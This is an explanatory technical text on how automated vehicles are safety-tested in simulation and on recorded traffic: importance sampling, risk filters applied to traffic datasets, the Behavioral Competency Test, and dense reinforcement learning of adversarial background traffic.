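The method requires detailed knowledge of the vehicle under test. Step 2 uses the equations of the vehicle's controller, which here was a simple formula that responds to distance and relative speed. Feng and colleagues note that testers usually do not know in detail how an automated vehicle will behave, so they would have to use an approximate model. A poor approximation would push the traffic towards situations that the real vehicle handles easily and away from those it handles less easily.

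### Why the weights fail on long trips

Lane changes and car following each involve one other vehicle for a few seconds or perhaps a minute. A real trip on a busy motorway involves many vehicles, each making a new choice every second. Applying importance sampling to all these choices multiplies thousands of weights together, and the product becomes unstable even if each choice is altered only slightly.

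Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of runs needed is approximately e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the altered test differs from the ideal one that contains only natural crashes. D is the average, over the crashes in the ideal test, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each run is in the ideal test than in the altered one. In the cut-in example, the altered test crashes in 1 run of 1,000 and the ideal test crashes in every run, so D is ln(1,000) and e^D is 1,000. That is the average number of runs per crash, and an estimate with a 30% relative half-width needs about 30 times as many.

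Feng and colleagues explain that D grows in proportion to the number of vehicles multiplied by the number of time steps, so the variance of the estimate grows exponentially. Suppose that each choice by each vehicle adds 0.1 to D:

| What the test alters | Number of choices | D | e^D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap, speed and TTC of one cut-in | 3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| One vehicle for 100 steps | 100 | 10 | 22,000 |
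| Ten vehicles for 100 steps | 1,000 | 100 | about 10^43 |

The last figure is far beyond any computer. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the full theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis also depends on how widely the logarithms of the weights spread around their average. Where they spread widely, e^D is a rougher guide to the threshold, but a test with a D of 100 is still infeasible.

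Unstable weights are also hard to notice. Most crashes in the test have weights close to zero, and the few runs with large weights, which account for most of the true rate, may never occur. The estimate then settles on a value that is too low, and the relative half-width looks small because the runs that would have widened it are missing. A vehicle could therefore seem safer than it is.

Importance sampling can work with many random draws, as Zhao and colleagues showed with up to 119 in each car-following run. They shifted the distribution toward the most probable crash and kept the natural variation around it. This agrees with Au and Beck's finding in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* that, for normally distributed quantities, altered distributions centred on the most probable failures can work even when there are many quantities. In traffic with many vehicles, however, there are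 many ways to crash, and nobody can list the most probable version of each.

*How to Deal with the Curse of Dimensionality of Likelihood Ratios* describes the standard advice as avoiding importance sampling in problems with many variables. It proposes identifying the few variables that matter most and altering only those, so that fewer weights are multiplied together. This approach suits traffic because most crashes involve one or two vehicles and a few seconds. Feng, Sun and colleagues later used the same idea for long, crowded simulations in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*.

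## Picking risky moments out of recorded traffic (2017–2026)

Filtering, unlike importance sampling, does not require a probability for everything that can happen in a test. Software searches recorded traffic for short scenarios of a known type, such as a car cutting in, a car following another or a pedestrian crossing. It gives each one a risk score and discards those that score low. Engineers can then test an automated vehicle on the scenarios that remain.

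A filtered collection of scenes does not show how often those scenes occur, and its size depends heavily on the filtering rule. One research team found 827 risky events in drone recordings of German motorways, while another found 8,807 in the same recordings.

The triggers in the 100-Car study and SHRP 2 were also filters, but those teams kept track of the miles driven and had people check the flagged moments. Engineers who want to replay a scene also need the position and speed of every road user nearby.

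### Recording traffic from above

Olleja and colleagues used highD, a dataset of motorway recordings, to generate crashes for testing emergency braking. A drone filmed traffic at six sites near Cologne in 2017 and 2018, and software extracted each vehicle's path from the video. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes 16.5 hours of recordings, with 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes.

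A drone has no blind spots behind other vehicles, and drivers do not notice it. They may behave differently near a test car with a laser scanner on its roof, according to *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021). But the drone's camera covered only a little over 400 m of road, which a car at 100 km/h crosses in about 15 seconds.

The vehicles covered about 45,000 km (28,000 miles) in total. At SHRP 2's early rate of 77 near-crashes per million miles, that distance would include about two near-crashes. The recordings therefore contain many ordinary lane changes, one every 8 km, but probably few dangerous ones.

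Other teams recorded different kinds of road. The inD dataset covers German junctions, rounD and openDD cover roundabouts, and INTERACTION covers junctions, roundabouts and merging traffic in several countries. *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added six junctions with traffic lights in four Chinese cities. The German A9 dataset uses roadside sensors instead of a drone. Companies including Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and the makers of Argoverse 2 have also released sensor recordings from their own automated cars.

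### Scenario databases

Engineers need to be able to search these recordings by type of situation. PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, brought together car makers, suppliers and research institutes to work out how to test automated driving on motorways. One of its products was a database of scenarios. The project described scenarios at three levels of detail:

- A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a slower car cuts in ahead".
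- A logical scenario gives a range for each quantity, such as a gap of 5 to 50 m and a closing speed of 0 to 10 m/s.
- A concrete scenario gives each quantity one value, such as a gap of 12 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, so that a simulator can run it.

*The ConScenD Dataset* contains concrete scenarios from highD that correspond to a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. The recordings were not ideal for this, because the regulation then applied only up to 60 km/h and most of the highD traffic was faster.

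### The Behavioral Competency Test

A University of Michigan team developed the Behavioral Competency Test, which illustrates each step from recordings to a pass or fail. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a human driving test. The test covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or turning left across oncoming traffic. These skills relate to types of collision that made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021.

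For cut-ins, the team worked through these steps:

1. Describe a cut-in by two numbers, the gap and the difference in speed when the other car starts to move sideways. The other car then keeps a constant speed.
2. Extract 11,701 real cut-ins from Argoverse 2 to see which combinations of gap and speed occur on the road.
3. Calculate the least braking that would avoid a collision for each combination.
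4. Compare this with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins, and sort the combinations into five risk levels.
5. Choose test cases from the three middle levels, packing them more densely where the risk is higher.
6. Run each case three times, because an automated vehicle may respond differently each time.

The table shows the braking thresholds for cut-ins. The last column applies Seacrist and colleagues' formula for needed deceleration to a car that closes at 5 m/s.

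| Risk level | Braking needed | Share of human braking in this range | Gap at a closing speed of 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | up to 0.27 m/s² | about 20% | over 46 m |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | about 70% | 6.4 to 46 m |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | about 9% | 2.8 to 6.4 m |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | about 1% | 1.8 to 2.8 m |
| Infeasible | over 7.06 m/s² | none | under 1.8 m |

The limit of 7.06 m/s² (0.72 g) is the hardest braking the team considered possible on a dry road. The team drew no test cases from the infeasible or trivial levels, because no vehicle could pass an infeasible case and a trivial case requires almost no response.

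The Argoverse 2 dataset contains short clips selected for interesting interactions, so the percentages in the table may describe busier traffic than an average drive.

The test cases are new combinations of gap and speed, not replays of recorded cut-ins. The recordings supply only the realistic range and the thresholds. The team assumed that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass others with a similar gap and speed. Harder cases represent a narrower range of similar cases. The team added cases until passing them all would give 95% confidence that a vehicle had the skill. For cut-ins, this took 36 cases, or 108 runs.

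The 95% figure depends on the assumption that similar cases have similar outcomes, which is reasonable for a simple controller but less safe for complex software. In a companion test of whole trips, the same team found that the vehicle got stuck on a roundabout only when another car was in a particular position, a fault that a grid of test cases could easily miss.

The team tried the method on Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. The results are in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). Autoware ran 783 cases in simulation and passed 6 of the 14 skills. It never collided when it had to:

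- respond to a car cutting in
- follow another car
- respond to a car drifting over from a lane going the same way
- stop for someone at a marked crossing
- pass a stopped car that partly blocked the lane
- respond to a traffic light

One collision in any run is enough to fail a skill, so the eight failures vary widely in severity:

| Failed skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a marked crossing | 33 | 78.8% |
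| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| Car turning left across the vehicle's path | 99 | 55.6% |
| Car joining a roundabout ahead | 74 | 45.9% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Car turning right ahead | 72 | 2.8% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |

Liu and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of cases, but the figures fit shares of runs better. For example, 71.2% of 51 cases is not a whole number, while 109 of 153 runs is 71.2%. The team deliberately chose many hard cases and did not weight them by how often they occur on the road, so the percentages are not crash rates in traffic.

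Autoware also had the advantage of getting the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, so the results reflect its decisions and not its ability to detect a pedestrian. It was often overcautious in the skills it passed, and it reacted too strongly in about 81% of the cut-in runs.

The team also tested two skills on a track with a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving. Robot platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into its path, and the Tesla avoided them in all ten runs. This showed that the method works without access to a vehicle's software, but the track tests covered only five cases per skill, compared with 99 and 33 for the same skills in simulation.

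### How much the rule decides

The two very different counts for highD come from two datasets that appeared in 2026. The larger count is part of K-Risk, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations*, compiled from 20 existing sources. Six of them contain human-driven vehicles and 14 contain automated ones. An event had to pass three filters:

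1. **Risk field.** A formula scores each moment from the speeds, positions and types of the vehicles around the driver. The software keeps the top 10% of moments in each source.
2. **Abrupt manoeuvre.** Someone must brake or accelerate at more than 3 m/s² (about 0.3 g) or change lanes quickly. The manoeuvre must also make the situation riskier, for example by reducing the time to collision (TTC) below 5 s.
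3. **Predicted paths.** The software extends each vehicle's path by two seconds and checks whether any paths overlap. This adds sideways conflicts that the TTC would not show.

Some of these rules are loose enough to select ordinary driving. The risk-field threshold is relative, so it selects the same share of moments from a quiet motorway as from a dangerous junction. The lane-change threshold is 75% of the average sideways speed in each source, so an average lane change counts as abrupt.

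Huang and colleagues kept 31,398 events, 28,828 of them with human drivers. They graded 76.8% of the human-driven events as moderate, 19.7% as high and 3.5% as extreme. An extreme event had a time to collision under 2 s or a predicted overlap within 2 s. The 3.5% is a share of the events that passed the filters, not of all driving.

The same care applies to a test that Huang and colleagues ran on 262 of the extreme events. The human drivers in the recordings collided in 14 of them, or 5.3%. A driving program that uses a large language model collided in 12 on its first attempt and in 5 on its third, after receiving feedback on its failures in the same scenes. The human figure is a share of chosen near-collisions, so it doesn't measure how often people crash.

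Li and colleagues, the SinD 2.0 team, applied a different rule to nine datasets. They counted an interaction between two road users as a safety-critical event if either TTC or post-encroachment time (PET) was under 3 s. They left out ordinary car following, parallel driving and stationary vehicles.

| Dataset | Setting | Events | Share | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | German motorways | 827 | 6.9% | 50 |
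| inD | German junctions | 1,573 | 16.6% | 160 |
| nuPlan | US and Singapore streets | about 43,000 | 18.6% | 101 |
| SinD 2.0 | Six Chinese junctions | 32,682 | 39.8% | 1,453 |
| Waymo | US streets | about 145,000 | 40.6% | 1,320 |
| Argoverse 2 | US streets | about 115,000 | 48.7% | 1,506 |
| SinD | One junction in Tianjin | 7,790 | 48.7% | 1,120 |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore streets | 1,486 | 49.3% | 313 |
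| INTERACTION | Junctions in several countries | 19,478 | 75.1% | 1,524 |

The shares appear to be percentages of pairs of road users whose paths came close enough to compare, not of time or distance. The 827 events in highD are 6.9% of about 12,000 such pairs, although the dataset has 110,000 vehicles. Most of what happens on a motorway is car following, which is excluded, while at a junction almost everyone crosses someone else's path. INTERACTION has the highest share partly because its makers recorded busy periods at bottlenecks.

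The hourly rates have problems too. At 313 events per hour, the 1,486 nuScenes events would come from less than five hours of recording, but the dataset is 320 hours long, so the count must come from a small part of it. Li and colleagues call the figures for datasets recorded from vehicles approximate.

Even when the same rule picks events from two drone datasets, the comparison between them depends on the denominator. The event rate in SinD 2.0 is about 6 times that in highD as a share of pairs, 29 times per hour of recording, and about 420 times by distance, with one event every 130 m in SinD 2.0 and one every 54 km in highD.

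K-Risk's rules find an event every 5 km in highD, while SHRP 2's early count had one near-crash every 21,000 km. The terms "high-risk" and "safety-critical" therefore cover events that differ in frequency by a factor of several thousand.

The rule used to screen recorded driving partly determines in advance how many dangerous cases will be found. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, for example, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips in which a driver took over from a system that steers and controls speed. To find dangerous cases, they screened 5,781 takeovers at more than 3 m/s with nine indicators, including a time to collision under 2 s and braking harder than 5 m/s², then reviewed 749 of them by hand (13%).

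Four of the nine indicators were designed to select roughly the most extreme 2% of takeovers, such as those with the fastest steering, so they would select about as many from a very safe sample. The 13% is also a share of takeovers, so it does not measure how often assisted driving becomes dangerous. Wang and Zhou make the same point about the cases they reviewed, and add that estimating takeovers or false alarms per hour would require continuous recordings.

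The review still showed what happens in dangerous takeovers. In 323 of the 749 cases, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead, and in 82 another vehicle had suddenly cut in. In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the recorded sensor data omitted the vehicle visible on video, included it late or did not match it. A filter that used only the recorded TTC could have overlooked those cases.

### Learned risk scores and rare scenes

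TTC is a coarse measure for ranking scenes. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, found that TTC gave more than half of their scenarios a risk of zero. Their smoother score combines a zone of perceived danger, which stretches further ahead of a vehicle as its speed rises, with a penalty that grows with the mass and speed of the other road users.

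Calculating this score for every moment of a large dataset is slow, so Xiong and colleagues built a neural network to predict it from a short stretch of recorded movement. They trained the network on INTERACTION and tested it on FLUID, a dataset of busy junctions with risk labels.

| Method | Chance of ranking a risky sample above a safe one | Share labelled risky in its top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
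| Learned score | 79% | 80% |
| PODAR, an earlier risk formula | 73% | 77% |
| Time gap to the vehicle ahead | 68% | 73% |
| PET | 50% | 58% |

The learned score ranked samples best overall, but its advantage is smaller than the 80% suggests. PET did no better than chance, yet 58% of its top 1,000 samples were risky, so probably about 60% of all test samples were labeled risky. In ordinary recordings, where danger is much rarer, a far smaller share of the top-ranked scenes would be dangerous. False alarms caused the same problem in the 100-Car study.

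The simple time gap also did slightly better than the learned score among the top 100 samples, with 98 correct against 95. The extra modelling may add little for someone who needs only a few dangerous scenes.

The network can only approximate the formula that produced its training data, and that formula may not give a high score for speed and distance to dangers such as birds on the road or a loose object. Scenes can instead be collected by what is in them. Waymo did this for a 2025 dataset meant for end-to-end driving, in which one model turns camera images directly into a planned path. Xiong and colleagues report that the dataset covers 11 kinds of rare scene, including flocks of birds crossing the road and motorcycles out of control. Waymo selected the scenes from 6.4 million miles of driving, and they made up 0.03% of the data, or about 1,900 miles if that is a share of distance.

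SinD 2.0 also contains labels of this kind. One rule flags scenes in which a road user hidden behind a vehicle then crosses the driver's path. There are 1,286 of these scenes, and 31,005 in which the predicted time to a collision is short. A rule-based driving program collided in 3% of ordinary scenes, 30% of scenes with a short predicted time to a collision, and 63% of scenes with a hidden road user.

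These collision rates partly reflect the simulation, in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the program. Two programs that had learned to drive from data collided in more than half of the ordinary scenes, far more often than any human driver does. But the contrast for the rule-based program suggests that searching only for short times would find too few of the scenes that program handles worst.

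### What the discarded driving contained

Suppose a filter keeps 1,000 dangerous cut-ins, and a vehicle crashes in 10 of them in simulation. If the cut-ins came from 100,000 miles of driving, the vehicle would have 100 cut-in crashes per million miles. If they came from 10 million miles, it would have one. The filtered scenes are identical in both cases, so calculating the crash rate requires knowing how many miles the filter searched.

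Researchers can easily convert crash rates for selected events into crashes per mile if they have a record of the miles driven. Zhao and colleagues could do this for lane changes because they knew how often lane changes occurred. Many public datasets do not allow the conversion because their makers chose particular clips or the busiest hours before anyone applied a risk score.

Even with the mileage, the calculation assumes that the vehicle never crashes in the scenes the filter discarded. This may hold for a careful human driver, but automated vehicles can fail in situations people find easy. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They use it to argue for testing basic skills as well as extreme cases, yet their test excludes the trivial level.

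Filters based on manoeuvres also repeat the bias that Knipling found in truck data. K-Risk requires an abrupt manoeuvre, so it may miss a driver who drifts slowly towards a stationary queue without braking. The filter would also discard a recording of a driver who notices a child near the kerb and slows down early, because this real hazard produces neither a short TTC nor hard braking.

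## Removing uneventful steps from simulated driving (2020–2023)

Filtering recorded traffic can lose the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and importance sampling over a whole trip produces unstable weights. In 2021 a University of Michigan team avoided both problems by simulating continuous motorway driving and altering the behaviour of one background vehicle at a time, only when it could cause a crash. In 2023 the team deleted more than 99% of the steps from the training data and trained a neural network on the rest to decide how aggressive the altered vehicle should be.

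Both methods cut the number of simulated tests needed to measure a crash rate by a factor of hundreds to thousands. Both also rely on predicting how the vehicle under test will react, and a wrong prediction can make the estimated crash rate too low.

### Natural traffic with one dangerous driver

The 2021 method starts from a naturalistic driving environment, a traffic simulation whose vehicles behave with the probabilities found in naturalistic driving data. Feng and colleagues built the simulation from the Ann Arbor recordings that Zhao and colleagues had used and from a second Michigan project. In that project, 108 people drove instrumented Honda Accords. Feng and colleagues kept only motorway driving at 20 to 40 m/s in daylight on dry roads, which left 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

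Every simulated second, each vehicle takes one of 33 actions. It can change lanes to the left or right, or choose one of 31 accelerations between −4 and +2 m/s². The simulator picks the action at random, in proportion to how often real drivers took each one at similar speeds and distances.

The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment uses the same traffic but lets one background vehicle misbehave at certain moments. To choose the vehicle and the moment, the simulator calculates the criticality of every manoeuvre:

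criticality = exposure × chance of a crash

Exposure here is the probability that a real driver would make the manoeuvre in that situation, not the amount of driving. The chance of a crash is the probability that the manoeuvre leads to a collision with the vehicle under test. Each simulated second then has four steps:

1. Calculate the criticality of each manoeuvre open to each nearby background vehicle, and add up the total for each vehicle.
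2. Select the vehicle with the highest total. If all the totals are zero, every vehicle behaves naturally for that second.
3. Draw the selected vehicle's manoeuvre from altered probabilities, and record the likelihood weight.
4. Draw all the other vehicles' manoeuvres from their natural probabilities.

The altered probabilities are a mixture of natural behaviour and criticality:

probability in the test = ε × exposure + (1 − ε) × criticality ÷ total criticality

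The number ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much natural behaviour remains. Suppose the selected vehicle is directly ahead of the vehicle under test, has three possible manoeuvres, and ε is 0.5:

| Manoeuvre | Exposure | Chance of a crash | Criticality | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.4945 | 2 |
| Brakes moderately | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.029 | 0.35 |
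| Brakes hard | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.477 | 0.0021 |

Hard braking becomes 477 times as common, while moderate braking becomes only about three times as common because it rarely leads to a crash.

The product of exposure and crash chance is the right quantity because, with exact crash chances and no natural behaviour mixed in, it would give every crash the same weight, which is ideal for importance sampling. The weight of a manoeuvre would be the vehicle's total criticality divided by the manoeuvre's crash chance. In the example, hard braking would have a weight of 0.000021 ÷ 0.02. If the vehicle under test reacts predictably, the total criticality one second later is 0.02, the crash chance created by the hard braking. A second manoeuvre that makes the crash certain would then have a weight of 0.02 ÷ 1. Multiplying the two weights cancels the 0.02 and leaves 0.000021, the chance of a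 crash at the start. Any other route to a crash would give the same product.

Nobody knows the exact chances of a crash, so the test keeps some natural behaviour as a safeguard. The altered probability of a manoeuvre is always at least ε times its natural probability, so no single weight can exceed 1 ÷ ε.

### Why altering a few choices keeps the weights stable

A manoeuvre that the test leaves unaltered has a weight of exactly 1, so it adds nothing to the spread of the weights. Feng and colleagues tested two simulated automated vehicles and altered the background vehicles' manoeuvres an average of 6.5 times per mile for one and 5.4 for the other. The eight nearest vehicles made 381 and 351 manoeuvres per mile, so the test altered less than 2% of them.

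Each test covered 400 m (about a quarter of a mile), which works out to about 95 nearby manoeuvres for the first vehicle, of which the test altered 1.6. If each altered choice added 0.1 to the divergence D, as in the earlier illustration of long trips, e^D would be about 13,000 with all 95 altered and about 1.2 with 1.6 altered. The real difference is smaller, because the test changes the few choices it selects much more strongly.

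Feng and colleagues proved that the variance of the crash estimate is the sum of two parts. The first grows with the number of altered choices, regardless of how many other vehicles are on the road. The second measures how much the chance of a crash still depends on the unaltered choices. This second part is small if a single background vehicle causes the danger, but it can be large if a crash requires two vehicles to act together. Feng and colleagues altered at most one vehicle at a time. In the United States in 2018, crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries.

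### Results on a simulated motorway

One of the two automated vehicles followed standard rules for keeping its distance and changing lanes, and the other had learned to drive by trial and error. The rule-based vehicle crashed about once every 513,000 miles and the learned one about once every 1.54 million miles. Human drivers on US motorways crash about once every 479,000 miles.

In 2,000 km of natural simulation, neither vehicle had a crash, a close cut-in or a conflict with a vehicle moving into the same lane. The altered traffic produced many of each. The next table shows how many 400 m tests each simulation needed to reach a relative half-width of 30%.

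| Vehicle | Natural traffic | Altered traffic, one run | Altered traffic, average of ten runs | Computing time on 500 processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 114,000 to 185,000 | 19 hours cut to 3–5 minutes |
| Learned | 141 million | 23,200 | 2,270 to 9,400 | 65 hours cut to 4–17 seconds |

The ranges come from setting ε to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of about 500 and 6,000 times, based on the single runs. For the learned vehicle, the single run took between 2.5 and 10 times as many tests as the averages, so these speed-ups are rough estimates.

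The learned vehicle crashed in 4.6% of the altered tests, roughly 300,000 times as often as in natural traffic. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 30 crashes, or about 650 tests, would have been enough for 30% precision. The altered simulation needed several times as many tests because the weights were unequal. After weighting, the rates of five types of crash matched those in natural traffic within that precision.

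The altered traffic also exposed weaknesses that a developer could study. In one run, a background vehicle cut in front of the vehicle under test, which swerved left to avoid it. The background vehicle moved back to the left at the same moment, and the two collided. Feng and colleagues suggest looking for such cases among the runs with the smallest weights, because a small weight usually means the background vehicle did something improbable and dangerous.

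The crash chances in the formula came from a stand-in for the vehicle under test, which Feng and colleagues call a surrogate model. It consisted of standard formulas for how drivers follow other cars and change lanes. A desktop computer took about 20 minutes to learn the crash chances for car following. For other situations, the simulator looked one step ahead and treated the result as car following. For example, the crash chance for a background vehicle that might move into the test vehicle's lane depended on how dangerous it would be as the new vehicle ahead.

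### Why long trips needed a learned policy

The 2021 method used fixed rules, which work poorly on long trips. At 6.5 alterations per mile, a 25 km trip would include about 100 altered choices. With ε at 0.5, a harmless choice at a critical moment has a weight of about 2. If the selected vehicles made 99 harmless choices and then caused a crash, the run's weight would include a factor of about 2^99. Such runs would almost never occur in the test, but the estimate would depend on them.

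A better test would have background vehicles drive naturally at most critical moments and aggressively only when that is likely to be useful. In the 2023 version, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to make this choice every tenth of a second. The criticality formula still selects the background vehicle and its dangerous manoeuvre, and the network sets the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that the vehicle carries it out.

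They trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. At each step the program observes a state, which here consists of the positions and speeds of the vehicles, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability. After many runs, the training adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The estimated direction of that adjustment is called the policy gradient, and each step contributes to it:

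contribution = estimated later reward × direction that makes the chosen action more likely

In a simulated crash test, the network receives a reward only when a crash happens. Nearly every run ends without a crash, and in the runs that do crash, most steps have nothing to do with the crash. Feng and colleagues call this problem the "curse of rarity". Their solution, dense deep reinforcement learning, trains the network only on steps at which the background vehicles' actions matter. Mcity, the university's test facility, describes this as removing the long spans in which other road users behave as expected.

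### Deleting the uncritical states

Let v(s) be the expected reward from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) the expected reward if the program first takes action a and then follows the policy. A state is uncritical if no action changes the expected outcome:

Q(s, a) = v(s) for every action a

All other states are critical. The training deletes the uncritical states and joins each critical state directly to the next one, or to the end of the run. It leaves out runs with no critical states.

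To see why this helps, suppose each run has ten steps, and at each step a background car chooses between two actions with equal probability. For the first nine steps it is far from the vehicle under test, so its choices make no difference. At step 10 the two cars are side by side. If the background car cuts in, there is a 2% chance of a crash, and if it stays in its lane there is none. The reward is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

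At each of the first nine steps, the chance of a later crash is 1% whichever action the car takes, so these states are uncritical. With two equally likely actions, a crash adds 0.5 to the gradient if the car took the first action at that step and subtracts 0.5 if it took the second.

| | Each of steps 1 to 9 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash after the first action | 1% | 2% (cut in) |
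| Chance of a crash after the second action | 1% | 0% (stay in lane) |
| Average contribution to the gradient | 0 | 0.005 |
| Variance of the contribution | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

At the first nine steps, the positive and negative contributions cancel on average, but each crash still pushes the policy in a random direction. One network handles all ten steps, so the contributions add up, giving a total with an average of 0.005 and a variance of 0.025. Deleting the first nine steps leaves the average at 0.005 but reduces the variance to 0.0025. If training uses every step, it takes about 1,000 runs for the random error to become as small as the signal, compared with about 100 if it uses only step 10.

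Feng and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which has three parts:

- The expected gradient stays the same.
- The variance never increases.
- The variance falls at least to the share of states that are critical, under one further assumption.

In the example, one state in ten is critical and the variance falls to a tenth. The formula also assumes that the squared size of a contribution is unrelated to whether the state is critical. This holds in the example, where every step has nearly the same variance. Feng and colleagues argue that it also holds early in training, when the network's estimates are still random. As the network learns which states are dangerous, their contributions will probably grow, and deleting the other states would then reduce the variance by less than the formula predicts.

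Deleting uneventful states also improves the estimates of later reward. Reinforcement learning often estimates a state's value from the value of the next state, and when crashes are rare, most of these values are still the random numbers the network started with. Connecting the critical states lets information from a crash reach the previous critical state without passing through the uneventful states in between.

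The strict definition would require knowing the effect of every action, so Feng and colleagues used an approximation. They treated a state as critical if the criticality measure indicated a possible crash within a short time, such as the next second. Other measures of danger would also work if they identified every critical state. A short time window could miss a state in which an early manoeuvre sets up a crash several seconds later. Deleting that state would remove useful information, and the gradient would no longer be guaranteed to stay the same.

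### Learning to cause crashes

Feng and colleagues first compared dense training with ordinary training on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. Over 400 m of a three-lane motorway, the network controlled the eight background vehicles closest to the vehicle under test. It received a reward of 20 for each crash and nothing otherwise. Both versions used the same learning algorithm and differed only in that ordinary training used all the data, while dense training used only critical states.

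Dense training removed 80.5% of the runs and 99.3% of the steps. By the theorem, this cut the variance of the gradient by about 99.3%. The network trained on all the data made no progress, while the one trained on critical states learned to cause crashes far more often.

One learned attack is an example of why training has to join critical states separated by uneventful steps. A vehicle ahead on the right cut in and made the vehicle under test brake. For the next 2.8 seconds, the background vehicles' actions did not matter, so dense training skipped those 28 steps. A vehicle behind on the right then changed lanes and caused a crash. By joining the states on either side of the skipped steps, dense training linked the crash directly to the cut-in.

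Like any search for the worst case, this does not give a crash rate.

### Why ordinary training hid crashes

To measure a crash rate, the network must learn a test that makes the weighted estimate precise. The variance of that estimate rises with the average squared weight of the crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore gave each training run that ended in a crash a negative reward:

reward = −(weight under the network's policy) × (weight under the policy that produced the run)

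Runs without a crash received a reward of zero, the highest possible. In ordinary "on-policy" training, the network's own policy produces the training runs and the reward for a crash is minus the squared weight, so the network can raise its reward by avoiding crashes with large weights altogether. The next table illustrates this with two invented types of crash. Each happens once per million runs in natural traffic, and the network has made type A common and type B very rare.

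| | Crash type A | Crash type B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in natural traffic | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Frequency in the network's test | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| Weight in the network's test | 0.001 | 50 |
| Contribution to the average squared weight | 0.000000001 | 0.00005 |
| Expected number in 100,000 runs of the network's test | 100 | 0.002 |
| Expected number in 100,000 runs of a fixed policy that makes each crash 100 times as common as in natural traffic | 10 | 10 |

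Type B crashes account for nearly all of the variance, but 100,000 runs of the network's own test would almost certainly contain none of them. The test would therefore appear excellent during training, although its estimated crash rate would be about half the true rate.

Feng and colleagues saw this happen during on-policy training. Crashes became much more common, which looked like success, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem with off-policy training, in which a fixed policy produces all the training runs. At each critical moment, that policy performs the dangerous manoeuvre with 1% probability and otherwise behaves naturally. In the invented example, ten type B crashes would then appear in 100,000 runs, each with a reward of −0.5 (−50 × 0.01), and the network would learn to make them more common.

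In theory, the best policy for producing training runs keeps changing, because it favours whatever the network currently neglects. Feng and colleagues found that a fixed policy worked well enough and that the exact probability mattered little, since 1%, 5% and 10% were all effective.

### What the method deletes and what it reweights

Dense learning deletes uneventful steps only from the training data. In the finished test, the simulator still runs every second of every trip, and the uneventful seconds have a weight of 1. Testing takes less simulation only because it needs fewer trips.

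Only the altered manoeuvres in the test need weights. The deleted training steps need no correction, since they would have contributed nothing to the average gradient. Deleting the wrong steps therefore does not by itself bias the weighted crash rate, as long as the test gives every manoeuvre that could lead to a crash some probability, but it does produce a poorly trained test, which can miss crashes in practice.

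### How many tests the 2023 method saved

Feng and colleagues first tested the rule-based vehicle from the 2021 work on a two-lane motorway. Estimating its crash rate to a relative half-width of 30% took 190 million tests of 400 m in simulated natural traffic, compared with an average of 91,000 in the learned environment. The same environment also gave an accurate crash rate for the other automated vehicle without retraining, about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic.

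To check the weights, the team ran 234 million natural tests and 3.15 million altered ones. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the altered tests, at 3.2 per 1,000 compared with 1.6 per 10 million. After weighting, the two simulations agreed on the rates of different types of crash and on impact speed. They also agreed on how close the near misses were, measured by distance, time to collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET).

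The next table shows the results for the rule-based vehicle on different roads and trip lengths.

| Trip | Lanes | Natural tests needed | Altered tests needed | Speed-up | Runs deleted from training | Steps deleted from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 2 | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| 400 m | 3 | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 | 91.7% | 99.7% |
| 2 km | 2 | 48 million | 24,000 | 2,000 | 77.5% | 99.8% |
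| 2 km | 3 | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 | 79.9% | 99.8% |
| 4 km | 2 | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 | 61.4% | 99.8% |
| 4 km | 3 | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 | 58.9% | 99.7% |
| 25 km | 3 | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 | 8.8% | 99.8% |

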